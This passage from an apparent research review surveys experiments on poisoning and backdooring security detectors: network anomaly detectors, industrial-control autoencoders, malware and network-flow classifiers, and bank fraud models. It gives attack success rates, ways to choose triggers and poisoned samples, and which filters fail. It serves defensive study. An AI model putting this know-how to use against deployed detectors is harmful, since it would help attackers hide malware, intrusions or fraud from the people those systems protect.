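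The detector was also fragile without an attacker. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues tested the method on a week of traffic from the Abilene and Geant backbone networks in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007) and found it difficult to tune. According to Rubinstein and colleagues, that study also showed that routing failures can distort what the detector learns as normal traffic. The miss rates above come from a sensitive 2004 method, so they are weak evidence of how a current network detector would perform.

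### ANTIDOTE and the use of medians

ANTIDOTE is a version of the detector that replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the data from their own median. A few extreme values cannot easily change the MAD.

The nine traffic readings 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 1.2 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 1. If an attacker raises the last reading from 12 to 40, the standard deviation rises to about 10 but the MAD stays at 1. An attacker must control half of the data to change the MAD by an arbitrary amount, although smaller shares can change it a little.

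ANTIDOTE searches for directions in which the MAD is large. It also centres the data on a type of median and sets its alarm threshold to allow for occasional large remainders in normal traffic.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares the two detectors on Abilene data. With 10% added traffic, ANTIDOTE's ability to separate floods from normal traffic declined only slightly, while the original detector's declined sharply. On clean data, the two performed about equally well. ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the poisoned data and protected nearly every flow. Even before poisoning, the original detector was weaker against some floods, such as those between Chicago and Los Angeles, which left only a small remainder and so were easier to hide.

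These results are encouraging but somewhat overstate the defence's strength. All the attacks worked by increasing variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use to choose its directions. An attacker who knew this could instead make smaller additions to many intervals to move the medians.

### Detectors trained across many computers

Medians also helped protect a detector that F-Secure, a Finnish security company, designed to learn from many computers at once. It monitors which programs start which others. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word very rarely starts the command prompt, so it is a strong sign of a phishing attack when it does.

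Each computer counts its program launches and sends the counts to a central system, which adds them up. The model is used to find pairs of programs that are individually common but rarely appear together. It sorts pairs into categories, with ordinary pairs in category 1 and more suspicious ones in higher categories.

An attacker who controls one computer can report a huge number of launches for the pair of programs that a planned attack will use, making that pair look ordinary on every other computer. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) reports a test of this attack on five pairs of programs, using data from 3,149 computers, one of which sent false counts. Without a defence, the malicious launches ended up in categories 1 and 2.

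Two common precautions did not change this outcome. One scaled each computer's counts to give every computer equal weight, and the other discarded the largest 10% of the counts for each pair. The 10% rule discarded nothing from the target pairs, because each had at most six counts, including the attacker's, and 10% of six is less than one. Taking the median across computers kept every target pair in category 5, and discarding the largest half of the counts kept them in categories 4 and 5.

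The attacker controlled only 0.03% of all the computers, but at least one in six of those that reported a target pair. A low overall poisoning rate is therefore little reassurance when an attack targets rare events. Discarding half of the counts can also leave false counts behind. If an attacker controlled ten computers and five honest ones reported the pair, the rule would discard at most eight of the 15 counts and leave at least two false ones.

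F-Secure's researchers created all the poisoned data themselves and had no examples of real attacks on the model. The test shows what one compromised computer could do if the central system accepted that computer's counts.

### Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems run physical processes such as water treatment. A controller reads sensors, such as a gauge in a water tank, and operates pumps and valves. If an attacker makes the gauge read low when the tank is full, the controller may keep adding water until the tank overflows. An anomaly detector can catch this because the false level does not fit the other readings.

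*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tests poisoning attacks on detectors based on autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is large.

The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, including its weights and retraining schedule, and had to solve the nested optimisation problem described by the theorists with two extra restrictions. The poisoned readings had to avoid raising an alarm, because the system retrained only on data that had raised none. The retrained detector also had to avoid false alarms on normal data, since a burst of them would reveal the attack.

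Kravchik and Shabtai tested two ways of generating poisoned readings. One interpolates between normal readings and those of the planned attack. The other works backwards through the training process to estimate how each change in a poisoned reading would alter the trained model.

Both poisoning methods could hide an attack in principle, but only for a small set of attack types and sizes. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, the detector resisted both methods for all ten relevant attacks.

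In experiments by Kravchik and Shabtai, two poisoning methods failed to hide ten attacks from one kind of neural-network detector for physical systems. The researchers suggest that such detectors are more robust to poisoning than models for malware or images. Their results are too narrow to establish this, because another method might succeed and they did not run comparable tests on those models.

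### How the physical process limits the attacker

In Kravchik and Shabtai's study, the controller and the detector receive the same false reading. In some earlier work on evasion, the attacker could send one value to the controller and a more normal-looking one to the detector. Kravchik and Shabtai consider their version more realistic, because an attacker can more easily tamper with a remote sensor than break into the protected network behind the controller. This version is also harder for the attacker, who has to find a single value that causes damage and still looks normal.

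The readings also depend on one another. If a gauge shows a falling water level while the pumps are filling the tank, something is wrong. An attacker who controls only one sensor cannot change the others to match, but one who controls several related sensors has more freedom.

Finally, the process reacts to the poisoned readings. If the attacker lowers the reported water level slightly, the controller may pump in more water, which changes the readings from other sensors. The next poisoned value must fit the new state of the plant.

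A recorded dataset cannot react to an attack. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore extended the work to a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. It also added two datasets from real systems. The paper presents its two poisoning methods as effective and describes the work as the first demonstration of such attacks on neural-network detectors for industrial control. This suggests that the resistance seen in 2020 was not immunity. The paper also stresses that a process under active control is harder to poison, because its reactions can expose the attacker or weaken the attack.

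To avoid false alarms, the detector in the extended study raises an alert only if the error stays above the threshold throughout a time window. The attacker can therefore prevent the alert by bringing the error below the threshold just once during that window.

Leaving the detector unchanged is also risky, because it can stop working as the data changes. Kravchik and colleagues cite an earlier study of two datasets collected from the same testbed at different times. In that study, concept drift made a detector trained on the older data useless.

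### Why the results differ

None of these studies ran both the network attack and the industrial attack against the same detector, so the reasons for the different results are still partly inferred.

Using an autoencoder does not by itself make a detector resistant to contaminated training data. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) trained six deep-learning detectors on network data mixed with unlabelled attack records. At 12% contamination, the share of attacks that a plain autoencoder caught fell from 99% to 71% on KDDCUP, an old benchmark, and from 58% to 42% on a more recent dataset. Its alerts also became less reliable. The attack records were chosen at random, so deliberately chosen ones might have done more damage. Another detector, designed to exclude likely anomalies during training,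 held steady on one dataset, but its detection rate fell from 74% to 47% on the more recent one.

In that experiment, the attack records went straight into the training data, whereas the industrial system first removed any reading that raised an alarm. Filtering is only part of the explanation, because the Abilene detector also removed readings that raised an alarm in the gradual attack and still failed.

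Keeping old data probably also makes a detector harder to poison. The Abilene detector trained each week on only the previous week's traffic, so the original clean data was gone after one round. Kravchik and Shabtai's system added new readings to its existing training set, where the older normal data could counteract the poison. Kloft and Laskov found the same pattern in centroid detectors, which are much easier to shift when they discard old data.

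The network attacker also had more useful control over the signals. Junk traffic follows the same route as the later flood, so it affects the same links in the same proportions. In the experiments, the rest of the network did not react to the junk traffic, whereas in an industrial plant a false reading can trigger a physical response that works against the attacker.

In both settings, the size of an attack affects whether poisoning can hide it. For the PCA detector, doubling the size of a flood doubles the remainder, so poisoning that hides a small flood may not hide a large one. The industrial attacks changed sensor values substantially, and even on artificial signals the poisoning worked only for some attack magnitudes.

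The studies also defined success differently. Rubinstein and colleagues measured the share of floods that the detector missed, so a rise from 3.67% to 28% on Abilene was a substantial success for the attacker. Kravchik and Shabtai required the retrained detector to raise no alarm, either during the planned attack or on clean validation data. Under this stricter test, similar partial damage to the industrial detector would have counted as a failure.

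## Experiments on malware and network-intrusion classifiers

The attacks on anomaly detectors changed what the model accepted as normal. A backdoor in a classifier has a narrower effect, changing the output only for inputs that carry the trigger. A malware author could use one to get particular programs past a scanner that still catches other malware.

### How a backdoor forms

Suppose a vendor trains a classifier on 300,000 harmless programs and 300,000 malicious ones. One combination of feature values occurs in only ten of them, five of each kind, so it doesn't favor either class. An attacker then gets 6,000 more harmless programs with this combination into the training data, and the vendor correctly labels them harmless. Now 6,005 of the 6,010 programs with the combination are harmless, and the model learns to treat it as strong evidence of harmlessness. If the attacker later puts the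 same combination into malware, it can outweigh the signs that the program is malicious.

The vendor's usual tests would reveal almost nothing, because only about three of the 200,000 ordinary files in a test set would contain the combination, and the model's overall scores would hardly change.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that ordinary examples near the poisoned ones, and features the attacker does not control, weaken the trigger's effect on the model. The attack works best when there are many poisoned examples, when few ordinary examples are nearby, or when the poisoned examples lie in a part of the feature space where the model is unsure.

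### The route through threat-intelligence platforms

Vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, and they get many of them from shared threat-intelligence platforms. Anyone can submit a file to these platforms, which run it through a pool of antivirus engines and derive a label from the results. An attacker can therefore choose the file but not the label. The attack that Severi and colleagues studied works within this limit, because its poisoned files really are harmless and the engines label them correctly.

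*Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites earlier evidence that malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public tools such as VirusTotal and revise them until no engine flags them. Vendors cannot check every submission. Severi (2024), in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, points out that crowd workers can check images and text fairly cheaply, whereas vetting programs requires expert analysts.

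### Attacks on three file types

The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, each described by 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues attacked a neural network and LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees. They measured success only on malware that a model trained on clean data had recognised.

When the attacker could change any feature, 6,000 poisoned programs (1% of the training data) were enough to make LightGBM miss more than 97% of the malware carrying the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.25%, the best attack still made it miss more than half. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. The neural network was more resistant, and the attacker had to alter more features to reach a similar success rate.

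The attacker did not need access to the target model. A trigger prepared using the neural network as a surrogate hid about 82% of the malware from LightGBM at the 1% rate. Preparing the trigger with only a fifth of the training data changed the result by about four percentage points.

The attacker could control far fewer features in real programs. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which combines many properties of a program into a few numbers, so an attacker can hardly set them on purpose. After removing these and other interdependent features, the researchers were left with 17 they could reliably edit in a working program.

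| Files | Model | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs, any feature | LightGBM | 1% | Over 97% |
| Windows programs, 17 editable features | LightGBM | 1% | 17–44% |
| PDF documents | Random forest | 1.5% | 79% |
| Android apps | Linear SVM | 2% | 57% |

Severi and colleagues describe the attack with 17 features as only slightly less effective than the unrestricted attack, but the range in the table, which comes from their tests of defences, shows a large drop. Other runs with the same features had success rates between 43% and 55% at 1% poisoning. The weakest attacker they tested had no access to the target model, only a fifth of the data and a less conspicuous trigger. This attacker hid about 11% of the malware at 1% poisoning and 40% at 4%. An attacker with better access could make up for the feature limit by supplying more poisoned files, since the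 limited attack at 2% poisoning was almost as successful as the unrestricted attack at 1%.

In the PDF and Android experiments, the attackers were also limited to changes that should keep the file working. The PDF dataset had only 10,000 documents, and the results varied widely between runs at lower poisoning rates.

To check that altered Windows programs still worked, the researchers ran 100 harmless and 100 malicious ones in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. Every harmless program they altered kept its benign label, and the altered malware still worked in 61–66% of cases. Counting as failures the programs their tool could not alter, mostly because the files were too large, they estimated that an attacker could use up to 75% of harmless programs and 47% of malware. An attacker who writes new malware could design it around the trigger and lose fewer programs.

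Poisoning even a small percentage of a large training set can require an attacker to supply many files. At a vendor with 100 million training programs, 1% is a million files and 0.25% is 250,000. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough for language models of different sizes, but the malware experiments did not test whether a fixed number of files is enough as the training set grows.

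### Filters against poisoned programs

Severi and colleagues tried three ways of removing poisoned programs before training, all against attackers limited to the 17 editable features. Two performed poorly even against the more conspicuous triggers.

In one test on LightGBM, spectral signatures, a method that looks for a direction in the data along which poisoned examples stand out, removed 962 of the 6,000 poisoned programs and 45,000 clean ones. The method discards a fixed 15% of the harmless programs, and randomly deleting the same share would have removed about 900 of the poisoned ones. A clustering method found 3,825 of the poisoned programs but also discarded about a third of the clean harmless ones.

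The third filter was Isolation Forest, which flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest. It found all 6,000 poisoned programs and restored the detection of malware with the trigger to 99%, but it also flagged about 11,000 clean programs. This worked only when the filter used the 32 features most important to the classifier. When it used all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned programs.

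None of the filters worked against a trigger made of values that often occur together in harmless programs. Isolation Forest found only 204 of the 6,000 examples containing this trigger. But the trigger was also the weakest, with a success rate of 17% against LightGBM. On this evidence, an attacker had to choose between a strong trigger that a well-configured filter would catch and one that evaded the filters but usually failed.

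### Newer files and better-chosen poison

Later work has weakened that trade-off. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on the 2018 and 2024 editions of EMBER, using LightGBM and a 1% poisoning rate. It tested three kinds of trigger from the 2020 study and five new ones.

Success on the 2024 data depended on which harmless programs the attacker altered. When the attacker chose them at random, the three older kinds of trigger succeeded 47–78% of the time on the 2018 data but only 7–16% on the 2024 data. When the attacker instead chose harmless programs that resembled malware, success on the 2024 data rose to 72–99%. Utomo and colleagues took this approach from a 2025 study by Wang, Feng and colleagues.

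If a program already looks harmless, the model can classify it correctly without the trigger, so it is unlikely to learn the trigger from that example. A harmless program that looks like malware is harder to classify, so the model is more likely to learn to use the trigger.

Isolation Forest still caught almost every example of the two most conspicuous older triggers. But one of the new kinds of trigger reached a 99% success rate on the 2024 data, where the filter found only 10% of its poisoned examples. This trigger was less reliable on the 2018 data, averaging 79% with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over three runs. Utomo and colleagues limited the triggers to features they judged feasible to edit in a real program, 17 on the 2018 data and 19 on the 2024 data, so the set-up resembles the restricted attack of 2020. However, they changed only the numbers describing each program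 and built no working files. They also measured attack success and filtering separately, so it is unclear how well the backdoor would work after the filter had removed the poisoned examples it found.

Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, work with actual programs in *RAMP*. They consider a detector that reads a program's raw bytes and that the vendor updates by fine-tuning, or continuing to train the existing model on new samples. The attacker alters ordinary harmless programs until the detector is less sure of them, and so does not have to find ones that already resemble malware. They report that this attack succeeds substantially more often than one using a trigger alone, especially at low poisoning rates. The altered programs remained structurally valid, outside antivirus engines still rated them benign, and the defences they tried gave limited protection.

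Unlike the 2020 attacker, this attacker must be able to query the detector before the update and see how malicious it rates each file. A vendor could make the method harder to use by returning only a verdict or limiting the number of queries.

### Backdoors in network-flow classifiers

An attacker can prepare a program in advance as a single file. A network classifier usually works on summaries of many connections, so the attacker has to generate traffic that produces the totals they want. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*. Their models summarise a machine's connections over 30 seconds by counting packets, bytes and connection types, so one poisoned example is one summary, which may cover many connections.

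Their attacker could add traffic but not change or remove anyone else's, had no control over labels, and held a small sample of similar labelled data. The main test used recordings of university network traffic, including traffic from Neris, a botnet (a group of infected computers under an attacker's control). The aim was to make the model classify botnet traffic as legitimate.

The attack succeeded up to 70% of the time against a model built from decision trees at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and about 95% of the time at 1%. It was again less successful against a neural network. The attack also worked on a second botnet dataset and on a classifier meant to detect banned applications, where it disguised video traffic as chat or file transfers.

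The attacker did not have to query the target model, because simple decision trees trained on the attacker's own sample identified the important features, on average, at least as well as an analysis of the target itself. Limiting outside access to a network classifier would therefore give little protection against this attack.

The damage to normal performance was small but not negligible. The researchers measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The score started at 0.96 for the decision trees and 0.93 for the neural network, and fell by less than 0.037 on average. An operator who tracked this score on a trusted test set might notice a fall of that size, but concept drift could cause a similar one.

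Severi and colleagues then tested whether Isolation Forest could find the poisoned records at a poisoning rate of 1%. They trained the filter on clean data, which should have helped, but the filter's F1 score was between 0.012 and 0.019. This means that it found less than 2% of the poisoned records, or that less than 2% of its alerts were correct, or both. In the malware study, the same algorithm had succeeded only when it was restricted to the few most influential features. The network result comes from one test of one general-purpose filter on one dataset, and a filter that focused on the most influential features might do better.

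The attack's success depended heavily on how the operator summarised traffic. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the counts and totals with features that an autoencoder had learned from blocks of 100 connections. The attack then succeeded only 7% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and only 63% of the time at 10%. This attack was not subtle either, since the attacker's connections filled half of each poisoned block.

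### A backdoor from ten records in a million

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) claim to implant effective backdoors in a neural network by changing as little as 0.001% of the training data, or 10 records per million. The lowest rate in the 2023 study was 0.1%, or 1,000 records per million.

The results support this claim only in part. For one attack type, brute-force password guessing, the backdoor worked 28% of the time at 10 records per million, 79% at 20 and 100% at 50. Triggers based on packet timing were generally stronger than those based on packet rates, but changing two packet-rate features together brought average success close to 100% even at the lowest poisoning rates tested. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%.

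Spelter and colleagues do not state whether the poisoned records kept their true labels. They assume only that the attacker has limited control over the training data. If they relabelled attack traffic as legitimate, every poisoned record contradicted what the model would otherwise have learned, and a very small number could plausibly be enough. It would be far more surprising if ten correctly labelled harmless records in a million had the same effect. Their result therefore cannot be treated as a hundred times stronger than the clean-label results. They also do not give the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned records is unknown.

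The poisoned records may also be impossible in real traffic. Some experiments change a single feature, such as the packet rate in one direction. The total packet rate is the sum of the rates in both directions, so changing only one of these rates produces a record that no connection could generate. An operator who recomputed the features from the original traffic would remove the inconsistency and perhaps the trigger.

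### Finding and removing the backdoor

To find a backdoor, Spelter and colleagues look for features that have an unusually strong effect on the model's output. For each feature, they search for the smallest change that makes the model classify most attack records as legitimate. A clean model also has sensitive features, so they repeat the search on a reference model trained on a small dataset that the operator trusts. They then rank the features by how much each one's effect differs between the two models.

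The method ranked the poisoned feature first in two of the three cases described and second in the other. When the poisoned feature was connection duration, it scored 1.07 and the next feature scored 0.67, out of a maximum of about 1.14. When it was the total time between packets in one direction, it scored 0.89, just behind an unpoisoned feature at 0.91.

The ranking has a weakness as an alarm because it divides each difference by the largest one found. As long as the two models differ at all, some feature must score at least 0.67, so an operator would see a strongly suspicious feature even in a clean model. Spelter and colleagues do not report the scores for an unpoisoned model, which an operator would need to decide which scores are cause for concern.

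Once they have a suspected trigger, they can either remove the training records that contain it and train again, or repair the model itself. For the repair, they switch off the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger and then fine-tune the network on clean data it has not seen before. They report the following results for the brute-force attack:

| Poisoned records per million | Success before repair | Success after repair |
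|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 500 | 100% | 1% |

The repair removed most of the backdoor at every poisoning rate, but at 50 records per million a quarter of the attacks still got through. Spelter and colleagues note that this was the lowest rate at which the backdoor had worked every time, but they do not explain why the repair was less effective there. The repair also depends on finding the right trigger, and both steps need data the operator knows is clean. They tested the approach on one dataset and one type of neural network.

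### Gradual poisoning near the boundary

An attacker can also make an intrusion classifier worse at catching attacks in general, without using a trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *BEBP*, did this with records that the current model barely accepts as normal. As in the "boiling frog" attack on Abilene, each retraining moves the boundary of normal traffic slightly towards the attacks.

The attacker knew the training data but not the type of model, and could not change any labels. Over 15 rounds of retraining, the accuracy of a linear SVM fell from 98% to 73% on KDDCUP99, and from 99% to 54% on Kyoto 2006+, which contains traffic from servers at Kyoto University. Five other models also got much worse. The weakest model ended at 37% in the KDDCUP99 test, where a model that labeled every record normal would have scored 29% because about 71% of the records were attacks.

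These losses required a lot of poisoned data. The attacker could add records at every update, up to a limit of 7% of the training data. If that limit applied separately to each update and the attacker always reached it, the training set would have grown to almost 2.8 times its original size after 15 updates, and nearly two thirds of it would have been poisoned. An operator would probably notice such growth in borderline traffic well before then.

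### Working files and valid traffic

Of these studies, the 2020 malware experiments give the best idea of what happens when an attacker has to build a working program. Xin and colleagues also warn that triggers designed as feature values may lose their effect in such programs.

In the network study, Severi and colleagues took most of their triggers from real sequences of connections, which avoids many impossible combinations. Problems remained where related connections fell on either side of a 30-second boundary. One version of the attack generated some of its connection records artificially, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these might break the rules of TCP. They suggest that an attacker could discard the invalid records, but did not test this.

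Li and colleagues generated their poisoned points directly as feature values and did not turn them into packets. Their results and those of Spelter and colleagues measure how sensitive a model is to corrupted records, which is useful to a defender worried about an insider or a compromised database. These results are weaker evidence of what an outsider who can only send traffic could do.

### Old and easy datasets

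Companies rarely publish their own network traffic, so researchers reuse the same few public datasets. KDDCUP99 dates from the 1990s, and NSL-KDD is a revised version of it. The Kyoto records that Li and colleagues used are from August 2009. The newest intrusion data in the studies above are from 2018, so they don't include the attacks or ordinary traffic on a network in 2026.

Many of these datasets are also too easy, with clearer distinctions than most real networks offer. Severi and colleagues' clean models reached 99.9% accuracy and F1 scores above 0.99 on the 2018 botnet data. Spelter and colleagues chose four types of attack partly because the dataset contains many examples of each, with stable patterns.

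Accuracy can fall sharply when the test data come from a slightly different source than the training data. Before any poisoning, Li and colleagues' linear SVM was 96% accurate on NSL-KDD records from the same collection as its training data, but 76% accurate on the dataset's official test records. This drop of 20 percentage points is larger than the effect of many poisoning attacks.

The malware data have a similar bias. In the edition of EMBER used in 2020, each program labelled malicious had been flagged by at least 40 antivirus engines. The dataset therefore leaves out disputed files, where a vendor's labels are least reliable and a model is likely to be least certain.

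Better data could make poisoning look easier or harder, and the EMBER comparison by Utomo and colleagues gives evidence for both. Moving from 2018 to 2024 data almost defeated the simple attack, but the improved attack worked as well as before. The two datasets also differ in size and in the programs they include, so the data's age may not be the only cause.

### Labels and later retraining

The clean-label assumption is realistic for malware platforms, where several independent engines decide the label. For network traffic, whether it is realistic depends on how the operator produces labels. An operator who trusts whole machines may label everything they send as legitimate, so an attacker who secretly controls one can supply traffic with that label. If the operator uses the current model's verdicts as labels, as the attack by Li and colleagues in effect requires, the same feedback loop arises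 as with missed bank frauds.

It is much less clear whether a backdoor survives later updates. Severi and colleagues, Utomo and colleagues and Spelter and colleagues measured the attack's success right after training on the poisoned data. The closest evidence is the repair experiment, in which suspicious neurons were removed before the model was fine-tuned on clean data. It does not show what fine-tuning alone would have done, and routine updates do not begin by removing neurons.

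Whether retraining removes the backdoor probably depends on whether the vendor keeps its old data. A vendor that keeps every file and trains a new model from scratch will reproduce the backdoor. New clean files would reduce the share of poisoned ones, but slowly. In the EMBER experiment, the training set would have to grow to four times its size before the 6,000 poisoned programs fell from 1% to 0.25% of it, and at 0.25% the best unrestricted attack still hid more than half of the malware. A vendor that discards old files would lose the poisoned ones too, unless the attacker kept submitting more.

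Retraining less often would give attackers fewer chances to insert poisoned data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares models that never retrain, retrain on a fixed schedule or retrain only when drift appears. Models retrained only after drift were far more accurate than those never retrained, and only slightly less accurate than those retrained on a fixed schedule. However, with less frequent retraining, a model that already contains a backdoor would stay in use longer.

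## Experiments on bank fraud detection

A fraudster can poison a bank's detection model by committing frauds that the bank misses and later trains on as legitimate. Paladini and colleagues simulated this in 2023 and believe theirs was the first study of poisoning attacks on fraud detection.

### The simulated bank and its attacker

The study used 475,767 transfers made by 58,508 customers of an Italian bank between October 2014 and February 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, but the data contained few real frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones until frauds made up about 1% of the set. They generated these using a procedure that banking experts had validated.

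They trained six detectors on these data:

- Logistic regression and a linear SVM, which are both linear models.
- A small neural network.
- A random forest, which combines the verdicts of 40 decision trees.
- XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
- An active-learning ensemble, which combines the random forest with an autoencoder.

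Each detector retrained either weekly or every two weeks. In each run, the attacker picked 30 random customers with different spending levels and stole from them for up to two months. In the simulation, the attacker already had access to the accounts through malware or stolen credentials. The attacker could see the victims' past transfers and choose the amount and time of new ones, but the bank computed the aggregated features and assigned every label.

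In each round of the attack, the attacker drafted transfers that fit the victim's habits, tested them on a surrogate model and sent only those that the surrogate passed. If the bank's detector also passed a transfer, the transfer entered the training set as legitimate. The attacker then waited for the next retraining before trying larger amounts. If the detector flagged a transfer, the bank froze the account and the attacker could no longer target that victim.

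The white-box attacker had an exact copy of the detector. The grey-box attacker knew only its features and retraining schedule, and the black-box attacker knew neither. The grey-box and black-box attackers trained their surrogates on older transfers from the same bank, made in 2012 and 2013. The researchers list the use of the same bank's data as a limitation. A criminal would find any such dataset hard to obtain, and one from another bank might produce a worse surrogate.

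### How much the attacker stole

The attacker stole an average of €41,995 to €388,342 with black-box or grey-box knowledge, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. With full knowledge, the average reached €1,029,231. The ranges in the table cover three strategies, from conservative to greedy, against detectors that retrained every two weeks. Each figure behind those ranges is an average of three runs.

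| Detector | False positive rate before the attack | Stolen with limited knowledge | Stolen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-learning ensemble | 9.4% | €47,000–63,000 | €213,000–328,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €42,000–105,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €117,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €188,000–388,000 | €362,000–871,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €218,000–310,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
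| Linear SVM | 4.4% | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |

The bank's detectors caught the attacker with limited knowledge at some point for 53–91% of victims, in some cases only after several successful thefts. The attacker's surrogate model rejected about nine in ten draft transfers, and the bank's detectors passed 49–83% of the transfers the attacker sent. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule did not consistently help. The white-box attacker sent only transfers that an exact copy of the detector had already passed, so the bank caught none of them.

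The random forest and the active-learning ensemble lost the least money, but they also raised the most false alarms. The test period contained about 170,000 transfers, so the ensemble's false positive rate implies roughly 16,000 false alarms, compared with about 7,400 for the SVM. The ranking by money lost may therefore depend more on how readily each detector raised an alarm than on how well it resisted poisoning. A fairer comparison would set all six detectors to the same false positive rate.

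Even the SVM flagged transactions readily, because the researchers tuned every model to treat a missed fraud as far worse than a false alarm. Only between one in nine and one in five alerts were real frauds. Paladini and colleagues consider detectors that flag this readily the hardest to attack, so a bank that could not investigate this many alerts might lose more with a less sensitive detector.

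Logistic regression and the SVM also caught frauds earlier in the attack than the random forest and the ensemble did. The median time to detection for the frauds they caught was 3 to 5 days, compared with 9 to 16 days for the other two. The tree-based detectors apparently kept catching frauds as the amounts grew, whereas the linear ones mostly caught an attacker early or not at all.

*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022), a later master's thesis from the same university, reported larger thefts. It tested eight detectors with 15 victims and gave the attacker control over more features. With full knowledge and a conservative strategy, the attacker stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy, but only about €70,000 to €175,000 through transfers abroad, which the detectors treated as more suspicious. With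 grey-box knowledge, the detection rate was between 0% and 50%. Ventura chose victims who met certain criteria, so these losses may not apply to ordinary customers.

In another thesis from the university, Biarese tested attacks that improve a transfer step by step, much as Biggio and colleagues moved their poisoned record. These attacks also stole money, but unless the attacker knew everything about the detector, they stole far less than attacks that used only a model's decisions. Biarese attributes the difference to a less accurate surrogate.

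### Sixty-four transfers among 475,767

The attacker needed very few transfers. In the black-box test of the greedy strategy against the active-learning ensemble, the poisoning rate was 0.01352%. At that rate, about 64 of 475,767 transfers were missed frauds, worth roughly €970 each on average. Across all the tests in which the attacker had limited knowledge, the number of missed frauds ranged from about 55 to 114.

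*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, which has a co-author at the payment company Worldline, considers poisoning impractical because payment systems process so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to add enough of their own to affect training. It therefore concentrates on evasion. The objection to poisoning seems strong when the attacker supplies only about one in 7,400 training records.

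But the 64 transfers came from at most 30 accounts. The average customer in the dataset made only about eight transfers in five months. Carminati, Santini and colleagues studied very similar data earlier, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), and found that even customers with more than five transfers a month made a median of 11.

Suppose a customer makes 11 transfers in a month, averaging €200, and the bank misses four frauds of €500 each. The frauds make up less than 0.001% of the bank's dataset but 27% of this customer's transfers that month. They raise the customer's average transfer from €200 to €280, so a €600 transfer is now about twice the average instead of three times.

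For a centroid detector, the attacker's long-run progress depended on their share of the updates, and a share of 27% would be substantial. That result applies only partly here, because the six detectors learned one model from all customers' transfers and used each customer's history to compute the model's inputs. The attacker's large share of one customer's history therefore directly affects the features of the next transfer, but their influence on the model depends on their much smaller share of the whole dataset.

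### Evasion, altered histories and retraining

A missed fraud can help the attacker in three ways, and only one of them corrupts the model:

- Evasion: the transfer passes the current model, and the attacker keeps the money.
- Altered history: the missed transfer becomes part of the customer's record, so the next fraud looks more normal even if the model never changes.
- Retraining: the bank trains on the transfer with the label "legitimate", which may change how the model scores later transfers.

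Evasion alone probably explains much of the loss. Carminati and colleagues simulated evasion without poisoning and found that 60–100% of the frauds went undetected, depending on the detector. In the poisoning study, 49–83% went undetected when the attacker had limited knowledge, and 100% when the attacker had full knowledge. The two studies used different sets of detectors and features, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that poisoning raised the share of undetected frauds.

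The altered histories could also have had a large effect. The bank's system computed averages, totals and counts over periods of up to 30 days, using only transfers it treated as legitimate. All six detectors shared 20 features, 12 of which described the customer's past transfers to the same recipient account. If an attacker paid the same account twice and the system missed the first payment, the recipient would already look familiar when the second was made. This effect is immediate and doesn't require retraining the detectors.

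The effect of retraining is the hardest to see. In the example with 64 missed frauds, the training set also contained about 4,800 correctly labeled frauds, so the mislabeled ones equaled only about 1.3% of that number. The detectors gave recent transfers more weight, but a transfer from five months earlier still counted about 43% as much as a new one. A small number of similar examples could still change how a model classifies a narrow group of transfers, as the backdoor experiments show, but this study did not measure such a change.

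Paladini and colleagues compare only retraining every week with retraining every two weeks, and find no substantial difference in most cases. The exception was the neural network under a white-box attack, where losses were €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining and €461,355 to €555,422 with retraining every two weeks. They do not report a run against a detector that never retrained, which would have separated the effect of retraining from the other two effects.

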